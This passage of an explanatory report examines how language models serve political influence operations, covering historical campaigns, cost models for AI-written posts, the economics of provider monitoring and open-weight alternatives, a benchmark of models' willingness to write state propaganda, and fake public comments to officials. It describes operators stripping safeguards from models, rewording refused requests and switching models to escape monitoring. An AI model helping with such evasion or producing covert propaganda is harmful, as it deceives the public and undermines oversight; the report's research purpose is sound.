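# How language models are used for political influence: mass messages, fake news sites and one-to-one chatbots

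## Influence operations and the three tactics forecast in 2023

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it or how they coordinate it. Governments, political parties, companies and lone activists run such operations, often against audiences in their own country. The message can be true, as when one office posts a true story under fifty invented names. Some operators try to persuade people or rouse those who already agree with them. Others only want to crowd an awkward subject out of view, which can work even if nobody believes what they post.

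Until a few years ago, people had to write all this material. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, can write, rewrite, translate and converse. They can now do most of the writing, and operators in many countries use them for it. Judging what has changed is easier with four separate measures: how much text an operator produces, how many people it reaches, how many engage with it by liking, sharing or answering, and how many change their minds. A model immediately increases the amount of text, but the other three also depend on accounts and audiences. Changed minds are the hardest to measure.

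### Operations before language models

The best-known early operator, the Internet Research Agency (IRA) of St Petersburg, achieved scale by hiring many people. Its employees posed on social media as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and ran thousands of accounts between 2014 and 2017, according to the analysis firm Graphika. In *The Breakout Scale*, the investigator Ben Nimmo (2020) recounts that former employees described an organisation obsessed with metrics, starting with the number of posts and comments per day.

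Most networks could not write different text for every account. Many pasted the same text repeatedly, and this copypasta became a main clue that accounts belonged to the same network. Nimmo mentions an Iranian operation in early 2020 whose writers misspelled "U.S. Navy" as "U.S. navay", which let researchers trace the pasted copies. Other operators revealed themselves by misusing an idiom or typing a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe.

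The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, published long articles on a website named Inside Syria Media Center. The site posed as a newsroom with sources on the ground, but its purpose was to promote the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, and to discredit Western forces and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* reports that the site's Facebook page had 5,367 posts, with an average of 0.1 likes each. The articles spread more widely on other websites, where six personas (invented identities under which an operator posts or chats) placed them. This practice is called laundering, in which a claim passes through other outlets or names until its source is hidden and it looks independent. The researchers counted 142 domains that carried the articles, though that count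 does not show how many people read them.

Such personas had to get past editors. From February 2016 a self-described "beginner freelance journalist" named Alice Donovan sent the American site CounterPunch a submission every month or so, and the site ran five of them. In November 2017 a Washington Post reporter told the editors that the FBI believed she did not exist. The editors then searched the web for phrases from her work, as they recount in CounterPunch's *Go Ask Alice* (2017). Her piece on an airstrike in Syria matched, word for word, an article that Sophie Mangal of Inside Syria Media Center had published the same day. An article on Montenegro under Donovan's name opened with one writer's paragraphs and closed with another's. When the editors contacted Mangal, who was also a GRU invention, she claimed that the airstrike piece was hers and that she did not know Donovan. They had turned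 down dozens of Mangal's submissions over the previous year, largely because the prose was awkward. They never found out who wrote as Donovan, but they imagined somebody "getting bored and lazy" as deadlines approached.

### The forecast

In January 2023, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023), on how language models might change influence operations. The paper drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 specialists. It grouped its predictions by a framework that investigators already used, which covers actors (who runs an operation), behaviours (how they run it) and content (what the messages contain). Investigators look at all three because one of them may be genuine. For example, real activists sometimes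 use fake accounts to amplify themselves, and someone posing as an activist can post an authentic video.

On actors, the 2023 paper predicted that cheap text would draw in people who could not have afforded an operation before, and would favour influence-for-hire, in which a company runs operations for paying clients. It warned that an AI provider's rules about who may use its model would do little against such firms, because a marketing agency has ordinary reasons to buy access. The warning has held up, since in two of the nine operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a working advertising or marketing firm ran the campaign alongside its normal business. On content, the 2023 paper predicted that models would write in the idiom of a country the operator did not know and word each account's posts differently, which would deprive investigators of a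 clue known as copypasta, the same text repeated across accounts.

The 2023 predictions about behaviour cover both tactics that would get cheaper and tactics that would be new. Mass messaging, one of the tactics expected to get cheaper, means sending large numbers of short posts, comments or letters that seem to come from ordinary citizens. Investigators call it astroturfing when it makes an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. The messages have to seem to come from many people, and a language model can write for all of them. Researchers had already tested this on US state legislators.

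The authors also expected it to become cheaper to produce long-form news for sites with untraceable owners, such as Inside Syria Media Center. In their account, the GRU's personas exposed that site by plagiarising one another. The IRA learned from this and went back to hiring freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. Graphika found just 13 accounts and two pages on Facebook behind one such effort. But the freelancers were also a risk, because they began to investigate the publications that employed them. A language model can write an article in seconds, so an operator who uses one does not need to plagiarise or hire writers.

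Of the three tactics, Goldstein and colleagues expected only one-to-one chatbots to be new. A model can compose each reply as a conversation goes along, so an operator could deploy it as a social media persona, an email correspondent or a fake support desk. They cited research in which talking to a chatbot had influenced people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and expected language models to be more powerful still. The tactic was not entirely new, since IRA staff had manually messaged members of the groups they targeted, but no staff could keep up thousands of such conversations at once.

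Under both headings, the forecast discusses tailoring, which means changing a message to fit a person or group using data such as place, age or politics. Websites could already show different articles to different readers, but somebody had to write each version. The authors did not try to settle whether having a model write hundreds of versions would be worthwhile. That depended on how well a model can tailor from a few demographic facts, and on how much more persuasive the results are than one or a few human-written articles for everybody. The authors knew of an experiment in which articles by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, were nearly as persuasive as real covert propaganda. That result is relevant to the cost of generic text, but it does not show how much tailoring would add.

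Other conditions concerned the models of 2022, which could write about 1,500 words at a time, made up facts, lacked information about events after their training and took skill to instruct. Most of this soon became outdated. The authors asked when easy-to-use tools would reach the public, but ChatGPT had been released two months before they published. Recent news is no great obstacle either, because users can supply it. Anthropic found that an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet was using its model, Claude, to turn newswire reports into captions and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts.

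One of their doubts has held up better, which is that a more capable model may add little to an operation that floods people with short posts. The operator also needs a way to distribute the text and an audience open to it, which a model alone doesn't provide. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) compared posts that an operator had generated in the same batch. Some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, mainly because of differences in the popularity of the accounts that posted them, according to the report. In the cases that Anthropic examined, material had the widest genuine reach when state broadcasters carried it.

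### More messages or more versions

A campaign can grow by sending more messages to everyone or by tailoring messages to small groups, or even to each person. Sending the same message to more people takes little extra writing, and the expense is in accounts and advertising. When messages are tailored, a writer has to spend time on each version. For example, an operator who wants a separate article for each combination of four age bands, three political leanings and fifty districts needs 600 articles. At an hour per article, one writer would need fifteen 40-hour weeks. A language model that takes a few seconds per article would finish in about an hour.

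Operators also vary their wording to keep a hundred fake accounts from sounding alike, though all of them may be making the same argument to the same audience. This disguise succeeds if nobody notices the coordination, whereas tailoring succeeds only if the tailored message works better than a generic one. An operation may therefore produce a thousand different texts without tailoring any of them.

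### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo's six-category scale measures how far a message travels, because that is easier to observe than its effect on people. Outsiders seldom know what an operator wanted to achieve, and they usually find an operation after it has begun, so they can't poll its audience beforehand. But a message has to reach a community before it can change anyone there, and investigators can track its spread. They look for the insertion point, where the operator first plants the message, and for breakouts, when people with no part in the operation carry it into new communities.

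| Category | How far the message has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017: 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, none a couple of hours later |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
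| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media | IRA tweets that the Los Angeles Times embedded in a report in January 2017 |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians | The musician Roger Waters repeating the claim that the White Helmets were fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's hack and leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chair resigned |

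An operation's category can change over time. The Internet Research Agency's operation had little organic spread in September 2014, had policy consequences by late 2016, and achieved only a limited breakout on a single platform by October 2019.

Nimmo's scale also rates potential impact, sometimes generously. In May 2016 the IRA called two opposing rallies in Houston, and the invitation to one encouraged people to bring firearms. Nimmo puts this in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen protesters came, about 60 people turned out against them and nobody was hurt. He is even warier of raw audience figures. The press reported that the IRA may have reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook, but that figure covers only potential exposure on one platform and doesn't account for how often anyone saw the material. Goldstein and colleagues cite a comparison of Twitter users who had interacted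 with IRA accounts and users who had not, which showed no substantial effects on political attitudes in late 2017.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but is less suited to others. It is a poor fit for a chatbot that persuades people one at a time, because nothing the chatbot writes has to spread. Such an operation could stay in the lowest categories no matter how many people it persuaded.

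### How operations come to light

The evidence about an influence operation depends on who found it. Social media platforms can see how its content spreads, including whether accounts post in step or all appeared in the same month. AI companies can see how the content is made, because operators plan campaigns, pick targets and draft text in their sessions with the model, sometimes before they have posted anything. Once an operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer follow it directly and relies on public reporting, industry data and open-source research to learn what happened to the text. Some of the first leads come from outsiders, such as the All Eyes on Wagner project, which tipped the company off about a Russian operator in the Central African Republic. Coordinated publishing, a long-standing clue, can still expose operations that use models, as when one network of fake news sites published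 almost identical articles within three minutes.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot see how people use it. A platform may still catch the posts but will struggle to tell whether a model wrote them. In its summary of the 2023 forecast, OpenAI expected propagandists to move to such models if companies kept the best models under control, and some have. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) found that the Russian network CopyCop was probably using two versions of Meta's Llama 3, stripped of their safeguards, to write articles.

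When a model refuses to help with an influence operation, the work may continue where the model's developer can't see it. In a case OpenAI published in February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports, which is how OpenAI learned of the operation. The reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and they pointed to a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines.

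The known cases are a biased sample, and not all the biases run in the same direction. Operators are more likely to be caught if they are careless, use commercial models or post in the open. Someone who writes on a private machine and works through closed chat groups is much less likely to be found. Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred operations between 2016 and the 2023 forecast, and Goldstein and colleagues thought that was an undercount. Companies are also more likely to publish striking cases, and Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel. Most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, but in several cases the company had shut the operators out before they could build an audience, so those cases are poor evidence of what the operators would have achieved with more time.

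## What automation does to the cost of a message

The January 2023 forecast was that language models would make mass messaging cheaper. Later that year, Musser, a co-author of the forecast, estimated the saving in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). He compared what an operator pays for a short social media post when a person writes it, when a model drafts it and a person checks it, and when a model works alone. He counted only the cost of writing, not the cost of fake accounts or distribution.

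### The price of a usable post

A writer who earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts an hour costs the operator *w*/*L* dollars per post. At $5 an hour and 12.5 posts an hour, each post costs $0.40.

When a model does the drafting, the person reads instead of writing. Suppose a reviewer gets through drafts *a* times as fast as a writer produces posts, counting the time it takes to instruct the model. Checking one draft then costs *w*/(*aL*), and the model itself costs *c* per draft. Only a share *p* of the drafts will be usable, perhaps after a light edit, so the operator needs 1/*p* drafts on average for each post and pays for the rejects too. A usable post costs:

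(*c* + *w*/(*aL*)) / *p*

If a person can review posts five times as fast as they can write them, checking a draft costs $0.08, compared with $0.40 for writing a post by hand. If generating the draft costs another $0.01, the total is $0.09 per draft. When half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs $0.18, less than half the human price. When only a quarter are usable, each costs $0.36, a saving of just $0.04.

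Setting the two prices equal gives the share at which the model starts to pay:

*p* = 1/*a* + *cL*/*w*

The last term is the model's fee as a fraction of the price of a human-written post, here 2.5%. So the break-even share is 22.5%, and nearly all of it comes from 1/*a*. If the fee is small, using the model saves money roughly when *a* exceeds 1/*p*, which means a person can read enough drafts to find a good one in less time than it takes to write a post.

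| Usable share of drafts | Drafts per usable post | Cost with a reviewer, *c* = $0.01 | Cost with a reviewer, model free | Human-written post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $0.09 | $0.08 | $0.40 |
| 75% | 1.3 | $0.12 | $0.11 | $0.40 |
| 50% | 2 | $0.18 | $0.16 | $0.40 |
| 25% | 4 | $0.36 | $0.32 | $0.40 |
| 20% | 5 | $0.45 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

The price of the model matters little when a person reviews the drafts, because nearly all of the cost is the reviewer's wage. Musser used 2023 prices, when GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent. If an operator in late 2026 pays $10 per million, the same draft costs $0.0004. An assisted post then costs about $0.16 if half the drafts are usable, or $0.32 if a quarter are, the same as with a free model. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer, as many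 current ones do, can raise the cost. At the same price, a model that used 2,000 tokens per post would cost $0.02 a draft, and a post would cost $0.40 if a quarter of the drafts were usable. But if the extra reasoning made 95% of the drafts usable, a post would cost about $0.11.

An operator who doesn't use a reviewer pays only the model's fee. In the example, a million posts cost $400,000 if people write them, and $180,000 if a model writes them and a reviewer keeps half the drafts. Without the reviewer, they would cost $2,400 at the 2023 GPT-4 price, or $400 at $10 per million tokens, but the bad drafts would be posted along with the good ones. Musser thought that few operators who cared about quality would accept this in 2023, though it could suit those who only wanted to distract people. He mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which any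 reviewer would have caught. A later section describes a network that published whole articles without a reviewer.

### Musser's estimates

There is little public evidence of what propagandists earn, and nearly all of it is Russian. In 2014 and 2015 the Internet Research Agency advertised jobs at 40,000 roubles a month. Musser converts this to between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars, depending on the hours worked and the exchange rate, since the rouble collapsed in late 2014. In 2022 a reporter from the St Petersburg publication Fontanka successfully interviewed for a job at Cyber Front Z, an outfit apparently linked to the agency. The job paid $1.41 to $2.78 an hour for writing 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. The agency's Twitter staff had a lower quota in 2014 of five or six tweets an hour.

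Musser drew wages and output at random from across these ranges. The cheapest combination gives a post for $0.06, the dearest $1.91, and the average is $0.44. (Dividing the middle wage by the middle output would give only $0.36, but slow writers raise the cost of a post by more than fast ones lower it.)

He had no data on how quickly a propagandist can review drafts, so he drew on studies of programmers and assumed that reviewing is two to ten times as fast as writing. In one of those studies, programmers accepted a quarter of an AI's suggestions and worked 6% faster overall, which implies they reviewed each suggestion a little over four times as fast as they could have written the code.

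In 10,000 simulation runs, a language model began to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval: 12% to 51%). Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how quickly people can review drafts. A highly reliable model cut writing costs by up to 70%. With 75% of drafts usable, a simulated campaign of ten million posts saved $3 million on average, though the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

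A few governments already worked on that scale. Musser estimates from data Twitter released on operations it had removed that, by the end of 2021, accounts tied to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, those tied to Turkey 15 million, and those tied to Russia 5 million. Some of these campaigns were already cheap. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian tweets were automated postings from the Quran, so using a language model for them would save no money.

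The comparison also leaves out quality. For $0.12, an operator may get a newly worded post that is harder to trace than the copy-and-paste text that used to cost $0.40.

### Why monitoring adds little to the bill

A company that hosts a model can look for misuse and close the accounts responsible. Musser treats this as an added cost for each draft, because every draft carries a small chance of exposing the operator, who then has to spend between half an hour and two hours opening a new account and starting again.

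When labor costs $5 an hour, getting caught by the company that provides the model typically costs an operator $6.25. If 75% of the model's drafts are usable, each post costs $0.12 and saves the operator $0.28. The company would have to catch the operator on 3.4% of drafts, or about one in 30, to wipe out that saving. Musser's own average for this break-even rate is 4%. If the company caught the operator on one draft in a thousand, monitoring would add less than a cent to the cost of each post.

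This assumes that the operator's only alternative is human writers. Suppose an unmonitored open-weight model is also available, and 70% of its drafts are usable. Its posts cost about $0.129 each. Once monitoring adds $0.009 to the price of a post from the hosted model, the operator switches to the open model, and stricter monitoring adds no further cost. A detection rate of 0.1% is enough to cause the switch. Over ten million posts, monitoring can cost the operator at most about $86,000, compared with $2.8 million if there were no open model. Musser's average for the same two models is higher, at $740,000, with an interval from $44,000 to $3 million.

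Running an open model also costs money, though not much. Musser estimated that spending $600 to fine-tune one (train it further for a particular task) would pay for itself after roughly 130,000 posts. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay for itself only after more than 410 million posts, so he doubted that even governments would find it worthwhile for propaganda alone.

He also doubted that operators would always choose the option that cost calculations favored. Many may settle for whatever is easiest to use, and a government department whose standing depends on its headcount has a reason to keep its writers. The operators that Anthropic and OpenAI caught were still using Claude and ChatGPT years after capable open models had become available, though the two companies would not see operators who had stopped using their models.

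### Which models will write the posts

Refusals reduce the usable share of a model's output, just as bad writing does. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refuse to produce propaganda. Its system collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, extracts claims that would do serious harm if many people believed them, and samples 50. The researchers then ask each model for social media posts supporting the claims, using four framings that range from a plain request to casting the model as an influencer or campaigner. Another model labels an answer as compliant if the post repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse. These labels matched human labels 92.3% of the time.

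The July 2026 results cover 17 models from eight providers. Compliance ranged from 9.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Mistral's Ministral 14B. As a control, the researchers asked the models for posts on harmless political facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics.

| Model | Complied on state-backed claims | Complied on harmless political facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% |
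| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 78% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% |

If each model's compliance rate is used as an estimate of its usable share, the three Anthropic models would fall below the 22.5% break-even point in the worked example, Kimi K3 would just clear it, and the other 13 would clear it easily. This estimate is rough. Reviewers can spot a refusal at a glance, so refusals waste less time than bad drafts, and an operator can reword a refused request. The benchmark also selects for harmful claims, while many operations push milder material that models have less reason to refuse. On the other hand, a model may comply and still write something useless. The three Ministral models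 added invented details in more than 60% of their answers, which could embarrass an operator who wants to stay close to the facts.

The usable share also depends on the subject. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless facts but only 18% of those involving factual claims critical of China, such as that Taiwan is in practice independent. Kimi K3's compliance fell from 88% to 24%, so its apparent caution may partly reflect the same kind of filtering. Both models would be unreliable for an operator campaigning against Beijing.

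Model size did not predict willingness to comply. Mistral's smallest model in the test, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), complied with 87.9% of requests. Gemma 4 complied with 78.3% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 66.5%. Anyone can download these three models. Musser had assumed that the open model would be slightly worse than the monitored one, but several open models are far more willing to do this task than the most cautious commercial ones. If that makes more of their drafts usable, an operator in Musser's cost model would prefer the open models, however lax the monitoring of commercial ones is.

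All the requests were in English, and Quelle and colleagues think compliance is probably higher in other languages. They tested only whether the models would write the posts, not whether anyone would believe them.

They also reached the models through an online service. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, ran the whole process on ordinary hardware. He gave four small models eight political personas, from far left to far right, and had them reply to 180 threads on ChangeMyView, a Reddit board where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. In one condition the models answered the original post, and in the other they argued with the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models wrote 11,520 replies and never refused.

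Qwen3-30B, one of the four models, also checked the replies, making 115,200 judgements. The models' typical scores for staying in character were 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5. Differences between the four were small, so an operator would lose little by choosing whichever was easiest to run. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of the far-left and far-right personas' replies counted as extreme when they answered the original post, rising to between 69% and 85% when they argued with a comment.

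A good enough automated judge removes the reviewer's wage from the cost formula and still gives the operator some quality control. It is unclear whether this judge was good enough, because no person checked its scores and some of the replies it graded were its own. The models also often missed the requested length of about 300 characters. When they answered the original post, at most a quarter of any model's replies came within 20% of that length, so an operator with a strict limit would have thrown most of them away. Olejnik did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone.

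### Whether writing was ever the bottleneck

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier questioned whether cheaper writing matters much. They argued that false material was already abundant before language models, and that most people saw little of it. Those who consume a lot of it tend to be a small group who seek it out. On this view, demand and attention limit how much false material people consume, so a model that doubles the supply mostly adds posts that nobody reads.

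If writing is a quarter of an operation's budget, cutting the cost of writing by 70% saves 17.5% of the total. Quelle and colleagues cite leaked documents which suggest that Russia's digital influence effort costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A saving of $3 million on ten million posts is small by comparison.

Later findings also partly fit the objection. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for Graphika, found that the campaigns it examined had become faster and larger. It says researchers had expected generative AI to make operations more sophisticated instead. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts that the best models now out-argue expert humans in experiments, but finds no evidence that they are changing minds elsewhere. Tadepalli argues that if the technology works and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, its effects should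 be visible by now. This is a fair challenge, but weak evidence that there are no effects, because covert operators do not publish their results.

The reply to Simon and colleagues is that cheap text brings in new actors, as *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* predicted. In the worked example, $1,000 buys 2,500 posts from human writers, about 8,300 from a reviewer working with a model that is right three times in four, or some 400,000 from an unsupervised model at the GPT-4 price of 2023. A ministry could always afford any of these, but the unsupervised model lets one activist or a small firm write enough posts for a large network rather than a few accounts, provided they can get the accounts.

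Cheaper text also lowers the number of readers at which a message is worth writing. Suppose reaching one person is worth a tenth of a cent to an operator. A human-written post that costs $0.40 is then worth writing for an audience of 400 or more. At $0.12 the minimum is 120 people, and at $0.0024 it is three. Operators can then afford to write messages for a single street or workplace, even if the total amount of attention stays the same. The experiments described later show mixed results on whether such tailoring persuades anyone.

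Both sides of this argument usually measure success by changed minds, but not every operator is trying to change minds. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in their introduction to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, that Russian operations now rarely try to alter beliefs and aim instead to alter what people talk about. Renée DiResta, who also co-wrote the 2023 forecast, makes a similar point about AI propaganda in an essay summarised in Boston Global Forum's *When Virality Is The Message* (2026). She argues that the aim is often virality itself, and that people share things because they are shocking or funny, whether or not they believe them. For an operator with that aim, volume is valuable in a way the demand argument leaves out, because each extra post is another chance to go viral, even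 if nobody was looking for it.

The dispute was still open in October 2026. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that generative AI has increased the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but she does not settle whether they affect public opinion. Her examples also go beyond writing posts. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft their campaign doctrine, which is senior staff work that Musser's wage data do not cover.

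Automation has also begun to affect the cost of accounts. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, from open-weight Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics, with very little human involvement. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this. The campaigns were crude, according to the report, but they automated the building of a network. Musser had left that step out of his calculations and thought it might cost more than the writing.

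## Mass letters and comments to public officials

A campaign of letters to public officials doesn't need the popular social media accounts that most influence operations need. Legislators publish their email addresses, and an agency that proposes a rule often puts a text box for comments on its website. US federal agencies must also consider public comments when they write regulations.

Officials read mail partly as a measure of public opinion. In The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a former New York congressman recalls that his briefing memos before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and phone calls. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner explain that such a tally seemed informative because the effort of writing a letter shows that somebody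 cares about the issue. A language model can produce a letter that looks the same without that effort.

Small public bodies are especially vulnerable to mass comments. At the air-quality agency for greater Los Angeles, an agenda item usually gets five comments or fewer, so fifty would look like an outcry.

### Fake comments before ChatGPT

The largest known case came five years before ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring or blocking particular websites. It received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that 18 million of them were fake. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), a coalition of internet providers and trade groups called Broadband for America paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million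 of the fake comments. That is about $0.49 each, close to Musser's average of $0.44 for a human-written post.

The coalition hired six marketing firms to attract genuine comments with gift cards and other prizes, but the firms made up comments. Fortune (2021) reported that the aim, according to internal documents, was "volume and intellectual cover" for the FCC's chairman, though investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. Three of the firms, responsible for 5.3 million fake comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. Two of them had also used the same methods on other agencies and lawmakers, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021).

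The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 7.7 million fake comments on the other side to one college student in California, who supported net neutrality and used an automated script. The commission voted 3 to 2 to repeal the net neutrality rules that December.

Software much simpler than a language model produced the FCC comments, although *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, a Cornell University news release (Blackwood, 2023), attributes them to language models. One campaign generated 1.3 million comments by filling slots in a template with interchangeable phrases. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but they all share the same structure, so researchers could later sort the comments into groups. Only 6% of the texts were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of all the comments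 the FCC received.

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard undergraduate, tested whether a language model would remove that clue. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how he trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on public comments about other states' plans to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Idaho had just proposed a similar plan, and the federal government was taking comments on it. Weiss ran the model on a student's budget, looked through 2,082 of its drafts and kept 1,001, or 48%. That is well above the roughly 25% at which Musser found that a model begins to save money.

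Over four days a program submitted all 1,001 comments, 55.3% of the 1,810 the government received. Weiss then told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them. He also showed a sample of real and generated comments to 108 online survey workers who had first shown they could spot obvious machine text. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. The survey workers saw only drafts that Weiss had picked for coherence, so comments from an unsupervised bot would have been easier to spot. Agency staff, who know the subject, might also notice more than the survey workers did.

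Weiss had studied how advocacy groups use comment periods, and he told the Harvard Gazette (*Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments*, 2020) that he wanted agencies to understand the possible consequences of their policies. How serious those consequences are depends on the purpose of comments. By law, a federal agency must consider each relevant comment and justify its decision in light of what it received, but it does not have to follow the majority. If comments are information and not votes, repeated copies of an argument add nothing. The law review article *Fraudulent malattributed comments in agency rulemaking* calls the alarm over the FCC comments overwrought and attributes it to a misunderstanding of how rulemaking works, though it also supports agencies weeding out fakes.

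Disregarding the number of comments is a good answer to the FCC campaigns but a weaker one to the Idaho comments. Some of the Idaho comments repeated legal arguments that had already persuaded courts to block similar plans, and those arguments are worth considering whoever makes them. Others gave false testimony, including one in the name of a nonexistent Idaho social worker with 35 years of experience. An agency could rely on such testimony even if it never counts comments.

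### The experiment on state legislators

Kreps and Kriner of Cornell tested elected officials in 2020. Undergraduates wrote a left-wing and a right-wing letter to state legislators on each of six issues. The researchers gave these 12 letters to GPT-3 as examples and had it write 100 letters for each position. A program then sent a mixture of student and GPT-3 letters to legislators across the country, about five per person, one every other day. It sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 legislators in all, according to *Probably needs to be a law* (2023), a column in The Inter-Mountain, a West Virginia newspaper.

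The legislators answered 17.3% of the student letters and 15.4% of the GPT-3 letters. If the emails were split evenly, that is roughly 2,800 replies against 2,500. The difference of 1.9 percentage points is statistically significant, so the offices did treat the two kinds of letter differently, but GPT-3 lost only about one reply in nine. The results varied by issue:

| Issue | Response rate for GPT-3 letters, compared with student letters |
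|---|---|
| Gun control | Virtually identical |
| Health policy | Virtually identical |
| Education | Higher, but not by a statistically significant amount |
| Policing | Lower, by about 4 points at most |
| Reproductive rights | Lower, by about 4 points at most |
| Taxes | Lower, by about 4 points at most |

Kreps and Kriner used replies as a measure of credibility, reasoning that a busy legislator would not answer a plainly robotic message. Earlier studies had used the same measure to detect discrimination, by sending legislators identical requests under names that suggested different ethnic backgrounds. Reply rates work for comparing two groups of letters because whatever else keeps an office from replying should affect both groups equally.

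The reply rate is less informative about any single letter. Legislators ignored more than four in five of the student letters too, so silence seldom meant that they had spotted a fake. A reply did not always mean that they had been fooled, because suspicious answers also counted as replies. One GPT-3 letter on gun control began by introducing "Rebecca Johnson" as a single father. The legislator who received it wrote back to ask whether Rebecca was really the writer's name, and requested a meeting, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). GPT-3 also had more trouble sticking to a right-wing position on gun control than on any other issue, yet its gun control letters got as many replies as the students' did, which suggests that the reply rate is not very sensitive to the quality of the writing.

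The student letters did not come from constituents either, so the experiment compared the prose of two sets of letters from invented constituents. It did not compare GPT-3 with the form letters that advocacy groups have used for decades, so it can't show how much a campaign would gain by switching. With five emails per legislator, it also did not test the effect of a flood of mail. An office might answer one letter politely and still grow suspicious of the five-hundredth on the same subject. Nobody measured whether the letters changed a vote, or even whether offices included them in their tallies.

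When the researchers revealed the experiment, some legislators explained how they had spotted fakes. Some disregarded letters that did not mention the district. Others represented so few people that they could identify a fake sender by an unfamiliar name. One said that his constituents "write like they talk", whereas the GPT-3 letters were formal. These clues work only if the sender knows nothing about the district. John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany told Gothamist that somebody could take names from a voter or marketing database to make a letter seem to come from a real resident. It has also become harder to tell AI text from human text. The New Republic and Kreps and Kriner's article both print the opening paragraphs of a student letter and a GPT-3 letter, but with opposite labels.

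### The South Coast vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject rules meant to move homes from gas heaters to electric ones, and sent them back to a committee. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules would have set manufacturers targets for electric sales, rising to 90% of heaters by 2036, and charged them a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. The agency expected the rules to save about 2,500 lives.

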